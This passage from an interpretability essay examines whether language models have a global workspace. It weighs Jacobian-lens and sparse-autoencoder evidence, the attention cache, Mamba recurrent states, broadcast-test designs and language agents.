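The more reassuring of two readings of the 2026 result is that per-layer dictionaries miss little. The workspace was in the residual stream, which researchers had been studying with SAEs for years, and reading it took only a linear map at each layer, with no need to decode attention patterns or combine vectors from different tokens. The swaps on two-step questions support this reading, because changing the rest of a concept's vector while the J-space stayed fixed rarely redirected the answer.

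The more critical reading is that dictionaries had found much of the content but gave no way to tell which features mattered. They already contained SAE features close to the J-space, but nothing marked those features as broadcast. To discover that they were, researchers had to measure how MLPs and heads respond to these directions and swap concepts over whole bands of layers. Even the J-lens depends on all the layers above the one it reads. In his commentary, Nanda expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens does, along with many more unimportant ones.

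Both interpretations are correct, because one concerns the contents of the workspace and the other its role. Dictionaries had captured nearly all of the content that the J-lens later found, but little of the evidence that this content was broadcast. We learn little from either interpretation about the cache or the generated text, because the J-lens doesn't read them separately.

The reassuring interpretation is also better supported for Claude than for other models. When Nanda's team repeated the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, the poetry and arithmetic tests failed. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda says that experimental error or a less capable model could explain the failures, and that the factual questions may have been too easy.

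### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin and his co-authors distinguish three claims, each stronger than the last:

- Privileged set: the model can report certain representations and use them flexibly in reasoning.
- Privileged stream: these representations also form a unified whole, for example because shared mechanisms control what enters and how it affects the rest of the model.
- Full workspace: the stream also has the structure that the theory describes, including modules and global broadcast.

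They think the evidence for a privileged set is strong. They see signs of a stream but aren't convinced there is one, and they note that the paper doesn't establish modules or broadcast in the theory's original sense. They still accept Anthropic's use of the term "global workspace".

A set could fail to be a stream if its members belonged to separate systems. Suppose one group of attention heads makes numbers available to arithmetic circuits and another makes moods available to story-writing circuits. Numbers and moods would both appear in the J-lens because both can influence future words, and both would have unusually large effects because the lens selects directions that affect the output. But the two systems might share no mechanism and have little influence on each other.

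Evidence that the same heads relay all kinds of J-space content would count against this possibility. The broadcast heads described in the previous section provide some, but Butlin and his co-authors find it inconclusive because the scores are averages. Before the correction for random directions, a head that preserves half of the words perfectly (scoring 1 each) and ranks the correct word tenth for the other half (scoring 0.1 each) averages 0.55. A head that always ranks the correct word second scores 0.5. These scores are nearly the same, although the first head relays only part of the J-space accurately and the second relays all of it imprecisely. Scores for each word, grouped by subject, would show which kind of head the model has.

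A more direct experiment would swap one concept at a time at a single position and record which heads and MLPs respond, holding their other inputs fixed. The concepts should be of unrelated kinds, such as countries, numbers and moods. If there is a stream, largely the same components should respond to all of them, and more strongly than to control directions that affect the output as much but don't correspond to words. If different components responded to each kind of concept, that would support a privileged set without a stream. A failure to find shared components would be harder to interpret if the J-lens vectors poorly approximated the directions the model uses.

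Butlin and his co-authors doubt that the J-space exactly matches what they call the W-space, the representations that would make up a real workspace. A vocabulary can contain separate tokens for " dog", "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" but none for "sheepdog". The W-space might have one representation for dogs, another for sheepdogs, and separate ones for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. Counting J-lens vectors could therefore overstate the workspace's capacity by including duplicates, or understate it by missing concepts.

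The same problem affects the ablation results. If a model can still do a task without its J-space, the task may not need a workspace, or the model may be using a part of the W-space that the J-lens doesn't cover.

### What the Jacobian lens could miss

The lens shows little in the first third of the layers. The model may not have formed workspace content by then, or the content may be in a format that the lens can't read so far from the output. The experiment with blended countries slightly favours the first explanation, because it found a change at about the same depth without using the lens. A better test would estimate a concept's direction in an early layer from average activations and swap it in several kinds of question. The prompt should imply the concept without naming it, because otherwise the swap might only change how the model reads a word.

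The lens also has trouble with concepts that have no single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, which a reader has to put together. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia studied Qwen, whose vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases. They found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared in the lens when the model read ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and unexpected lines of verse. In one example, when they steered the model away from these tokens, it interpreted the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a remark about nutrition. The results are preliminary, and the published examples were hand-picked, but the researchers suspect that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar representations for which the lens has no single token.

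The lens also doesn't show how concepts are connected. If it lists "Alice", "Bob" and "chases", a reader can't tell who is chasing whom. If the model keeps track of this through combinations of directions, or by storing the names at different tokens, the lens could list every concept involved and still miss how they are related.

The largest gap may be the mechanism that puts information into the J-space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a passage in which the next word should be an adjective. When the model had to predict that word, it chose an adjective, but no word for the part of speech appeared in the lens. When it had to name the part of speech, "adjective" or a related word appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model therefore seems to put this information into the J-space only when a question requires it, and nobody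 has identified the components responsible. If attention patterns select what enters, a dictionary or lens would show only the result of that selection.

### Attention and the cache

The cache is less obviously a workspace than the residual stream. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls the routes that heads provide between tokens "attention streams" and points out that they are point-to-point links, whereas the residual stream is a single vector that successive layers update. If one head fetches "France" from "Lyon", other heads don't receive it until the first head writes it to the residual stream. The cache also has no storage bottleneck, because ordinary attention keeps every entry.

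But a transformer's workspace has less need to keep information active than the brain does. Human working memory fades within seconds, so the brain has to keep a thought active if several processes are to use it. A transformer can retrieve an earlier result from its cache without loss, as long as a lower layer computed it. The animals that disappeared from the J-lens may therefore still have been available at earlier tokens. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the contents of a model's workspace may change more abruptly from token to token than a person's thoughts do.

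They compare this with activity-silent memory in the brain. On this account, temporary changes in the connections between neurons can store an item without continuous firing, until a cue reactivates it. Attention has a similar mathematical form if we leave out the softmax. A head with query q then computes

Σ_j (q · k_j) v_j = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q.

The matrix in brackets acts like a set of temporary connection strengths. Each new token changes it slightly, and it produces no output until a query arrives. The softmax in an ordinary transformer prevents this exact simplification, but the keys and values also stay inactive until a head reads them.

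In a transformer, even keeping a concept active from one position to the next requires memory, because the residual stream at each position starts from that token's embedding. The concept can stay in the J-space only if attention heads fetch it again or the model works it out again from the current words.

### The delay test

Dehaene and Naccache propose a test of memory based on trace conditioning, in which an animal learns that one stimulus predicts another. The animal can learn the link without conscious access if the stimuli overlap, but seems to need conscious access if a gap of a second or two separates them. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested the equivalent test for Claude described earlier, in which "violin" predicts "river" and removing the J-space hurts the prediction only across a long gap.

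This preliminary result fits the theory, but it doesn't show where the model holds the information during the gap. The J-space could keep "violin" active throughout, or the model could leave it in the cache and fetch it at the end. Removing the J-space at only one stage of the sequence would help to tell these apart:

| J-space removed only at | If the J-space keeps the cue active | If the cache holds the cue until the end |
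|---|---|---|
| the first word | prediction suffers if the J-space supplies the stored cue | the same |
| the words in between | prediction suffers | little or no effect |
| the position just before the answer | prediction suffers if the J-space supplies the answer | the same |

Only the middle row distinguishes the two explanations. The experiment would also need a control that removes random directions of the same size, because predictions across a long gap may be more sensitive to any kind of damage.

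If removing the J-space between the two words had no effect, the J-space could still be a workspace. It wouldn't need to hold its contents continuously, because the cache would store them. The model might use the J-space as a common format for writing information to the cache and reading it back.

### Memory that a residual-stream lens misses

In Mamba models, a lens can miss information held in memory. These models have no attention. Instead, each layer carries a fixed-size recurrent state along the sequence and updates it at each token. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted one set of J-lenses to the residual stream and another to these states, then measured how reliably each set recovered known intermediate concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

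In Mamba-2, the state lens did better than the residual-stream lens on all six kinds of task. It scored 0.80 compared with 0.46 on arithmetic with several operations, and 0.71 compared with 0.30 on spelling errors. In every Mamba model tested, combining the two lenses improved on the residual-stream lens alone in at least five of the six tasks.

Reading a concept was easier than showing that the model used it. Editing the state alone could make a model name a different concept. But on two-step questions, edits often made the model say the new concept instead of using it to work out the answer. For example, if a question asked about a country's language and researchers changed the intermediate country from Brazil to Mexico, the model might say "Mexico" instead of the correct new answer, "Spanish".

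A transformer's cache is different because the model computes each entry from the residual stream at the same token. A lens at the right token and layer could therefore detect the concept before the model stores it. Wang and Reid note that in models that mix Mamba layers with attention, even their combined reading omits the cache.

### Finding a workspace in the cache

The cache counts as a workspace only if different processes use what it holds. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) develops a test of this use with small networks whose modules can communicate only through a workspace. One module knows who holds each object, and another knows where each person is. In one text, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second text, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen.

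They asked where the football was in the first text, but replaced the first module's message with the one it produced for the second text. If the receiving module ignores the message, it answers "room". If the message contains a finished answer that the receiving module passes on, it answers "kitchen". If the message names Bill and the receiving module looks him up in its own memory, it answers "hospital".

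With the replacement, 97% of answers in the four main networks were of the "hospital" kind, compared with 0.4% without it. In a version with three receivers, all three correctly combined the same message with their own knowledge in 84% of cases, which is close to what broadcast means in the theory.

But building a workspace into a network didn't guarantee this result. In two networks where a single module could read all the facts, replacing the broadcast changed none of 2,048 answers. Another network passed on finished answers in 511 of 512 cases, while one with the same architecture but different training data combined the information every time.

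He and Wu also tried part of the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary transformer. The model generated a name and later had to look it up in a table of codes. When they replaced the name's internal representation with that of another name, the number of answers that combined the new name with the original table rose from 12 to 71 out of 128. This shows that a later process used the stored name, but it doesn't show broadcast, because they tested only one kind of use.

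A test for broadcast could use two texts. The first says that trains to France leave from platform 4, trains to Spain leave from platform 7, and Marie lives in Lyon. The second changes the platforms to 2 and 9 and Marie's city to Madrid. Researchers would replace the cache entries at "Lyon" in the first text with those at "Madrid" in the second, then ask which platform serves Marie's country. The model would answer 4 if the new entries had no effect, 9 if they carried a finished answer, and 7 if it combined "Spain" with the platforms in the first text. The researchers would then ask about her country's language, capital and currency.

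If the same few entries changed all the answers, and different heads and MLPs used them in different ways, the cache would be working as part of a workspace. If each question depended on entries at different tokens or layers, the cache would look more like a store in which different uses read different entries. Bogdan and Lindsey's finding that the model uses different copies of the same trait to answer different questions is slight evidence for the second possibility.

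If the new entries had no effect, the model might be using a copy of "France" at a later token, so researchers would have to replace the copies too. Ablation can be even more misleading, because a model can routinely use a workspace and still manage without it. He and Wu trained two networks with a second route between the modules. The networks lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers with the workspace switched off, but replacing the message still changed 76 and 134 answers to the combined result.

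### The loop through generated text

Generated text meets the bottleneck and broadcast conditions better than the other sites do, because each token carries little information and every layer can use it at later positions. *Verbalizable Representations* suggests that a model may compute with its workspace partly by writing tokens and reading them back.

The condition about modules is easier to meet in a language agent, a program that connects a language model to separate components for tasks such as perception, memory and planning. In *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that if global workspace theory is correct, such agents might easily be made conscious, if they aren't already. In many agents, the components exchange information as text. A planner can read what the memory component retrieved, and its plan can determine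 what the agent looks up next.

The argument depends on the agent's design. If one component sends its output to only one other, the text between them is a private message. If every component receives the same text but most don't use it, the agent has a broadcast channel of little use. If all the components are the same language model with different instructions, it is debatable whether they count as specialised modules.

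He and Wu's test could help settle whether a given agent's shared text works as a workspace. Researchers would replace a note in the text with one from another run. They would choose the new note so that the answer would differ depending on whether a component ignored it, passed on its conclusion or combined it with the component's own information. The text would be working as a workspace if several components each combined the note with their own information, but it would be a link between two components if only one responded.

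For a single model, researchers have to test the text and the cache separately. The same sentence can have different cache entries depending on what came before it. Suppose a model writes "Let me check the other case" in solutions to two different problems. Researchers could keep the words in the first solution but replace their cache entries with those from the second. If the model then checked the case from the second problem, the information about which case to check would be in the cache entries, not in the words alone. If nothing changed, the words and the rest of the context would probably be enough to explain what the model did, although copies of the information at other tokens could again hide an effect.

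Per-layer dictionaries would miss a workspace in the text, even though anyone could read its contents, because they would have no unit for the process that links one sentence to the next. If changing the text had no effect on later reasoning or the answer, that would be evidence against a workspace in that text, but the model could still have one in the residual stream or the cache.
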